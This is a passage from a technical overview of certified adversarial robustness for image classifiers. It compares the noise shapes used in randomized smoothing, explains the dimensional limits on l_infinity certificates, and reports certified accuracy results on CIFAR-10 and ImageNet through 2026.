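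An l_1 attacker can move an input farthest by changing a single coordinate, and the cube's shadow in that direction is just one face. The cube is the best shape against l_1 attacks, and the round ball is best against l_2 attacks. For l_infinity attacks, the best shape is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. In high dimensions it is a polytope too complicated to sample from easily, but a round ball comes close to it. Yang and colleagues call these shapes Wulff crystals, after a physicist who studied the shapes that crystals take to minimize their surface energy.

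The theorem also covers noise that is not uniform, but it applies only to pictures where p_A is barely above 1/2. The ranking can change when p_A is larger. If p_A is 0.99 instead of 0.9, Gaussian noise of the strength in the table certifies an l_1 radius of 1.34, while uniform noise on the cube certifies 0.98.

Yang and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the noise separately for each radius. Against l_1 attacks of size 1, uniform noise on the cube gave a certified accuracy of 59% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. Laplace noise, the previous best, gave 39% and 40%. This made the certificate from uniform noise, which Lee and colleagues had dismissed as inadequate, the best available for l_1. For l_2, no spherically symmetric noise beat Gaussian noise. For l_infinity, spherical noise did better than noise shaped like a cube or a cross-polytope.

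### The limit in high dimension

The l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 has corners at Euclidean distance 8√d/255 from its centre. This distance is 1.74 on CIFAR-10, so with p_A = 0.9 the Gaussian certificate requires σ = 1.36, which is more than the range of a colour value. It requires σ = 9.5 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. Three papers from 2020 examined whether another measure could do much better.

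Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all d colour values. Adding ε to every value moves the sum by dε, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The certified l_infinity radius for any such noise is therefore at most a constant times σ/√d. For vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 2.24σ/√d and Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d, so another distribution of this kind could increase the radius by a factor of at most 1.75. Uniform noise on a cube gives a much smaller radius, which shrinks like 1/d.

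When Kumar and colleagues retrained networks on CIFAR-10 with noise of different shapes but equal variance, the share of noisy copies assigned to the most common class hardly changed. This suggests that a better shape is unlikely to help by making noisy copies easier to classify.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It requires the same noise distribution at every input and a guarantee that holds for every base classifier, so the distribution must stay nearly the same after any permitted shift. An ℓ_∞ attacker has at least d/2 perpendicular shifts of Euclidean length about ε√d, and the noise has to spread widely along each of them. The variance of at least 99% of the colour values must therefore grow in proportion to d.

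The theorem describes how the required noise grows with dimension, and the constants in its proof are small. For ε = 8/255 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the explicit bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.24 on ImageNet. The theorem by itself therefore does not rule out useful l_infinity certificates at these image sizes, although no known noise comes close to the bound.

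Kumar and colleagues suggested adapting the noise to the input as a possible next step. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers such noise and still limits the l_infinity radius to order 1/√d. The theorem assumes that the certificate uses only the vote share and that the noise leaves some base classifier able to tell distant inputs apart. It applies only to majorities that are slim compared with how well that classifier can separate those inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may depend on the input if it stays constant within the certified region. Varying the level helps because no single level works equally well for small and large radii, but it does not remove the limit.

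There are other ways around the limits these theorems set. A certificate could use more information about the base classifier than its vote shares, though Yang and colleagues report that one such method is 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a lower-dimensional space, where the attacker cannot use directions that hardly matter for the data.

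Cohen and colleagues argue that higher resolution should help, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of the noise. A larger version of the same picture should then tolerate noise that grows like √d, which would exactly cancel the loss in the l_infinity radius. Kumar and colleagues found some support for this with CIFAR-10 pictures at three sizes, where certified radii grew with resolution. But ImageNet networks were not much more accurate in noise than CIFAR-10 networks, probably because people use high-resolution pictures for harder tasks. The classifier then needs the detail in the extra pixels, so it cannot average them away.

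### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing makes the vote share change slowly even if the base classifier is erratic. The main alternative is to build a network whose scores already change slowly, which requires no measure. If the Euclidean distance between two score vectors is never greater than the distance between their inputs, then the top score's lead over the second-highest, divided by √2, is a certified l_2 radius. One evaluation of the network gives the certificate, with no sampling and no chance of error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters.

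For l_1 attacks, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results with uniform noise on CIFAR-10. The table lists these figures alongside those of Hu and colleagues and the earlier smoothing results.

| Data and attack | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_1 radius 0.5 | 74% (2020), 83.8% (2026) | smoothing, uniform noise |
| CIFAR-10, l_1 radius 3 | 40% (2020), 75.7% (2026) | smoothing, uniform noise |
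| CIFAR-10, l_2 radius 36/255 | 81.7% (2026) | LipNeXt |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 radius 108/255 | 55.8% (2026) | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, l_2 radius 36/255 | 41.2% (2026) | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, l_2 radius 1 | 22.4% (2026) | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, l_2 radius 1 | 37% (2019) | smoothing, Gaussian noise |

The 2026 l_1 figures come from a small Nvidia computer. On a Raspberry Pi the same method scored one to three points higher, so differences of that size probably mean little.

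On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing from 2019 still beats LipNeXt, and smoothing has improved since. The newer pipelines, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes them, add Gaussian noise, remove it with a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from pictures), and classify the result. The certificate of Cohen and colleagues still applies because it allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The denoiser raises p_A, and the classifier doesn't need to be trained on noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for instance, uses an existing network with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods still lead on ImageNet, although its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

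The l_infinity ball of radius 8/255 remains much harder to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) names networks with slowly changing scores as the state of the art for this set on CIFAR-10, rather than smoothing. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the test pictures at an l_2 radius of 108/255, but each of these certificates covers an l_infinity ball of radius just under 2/255.
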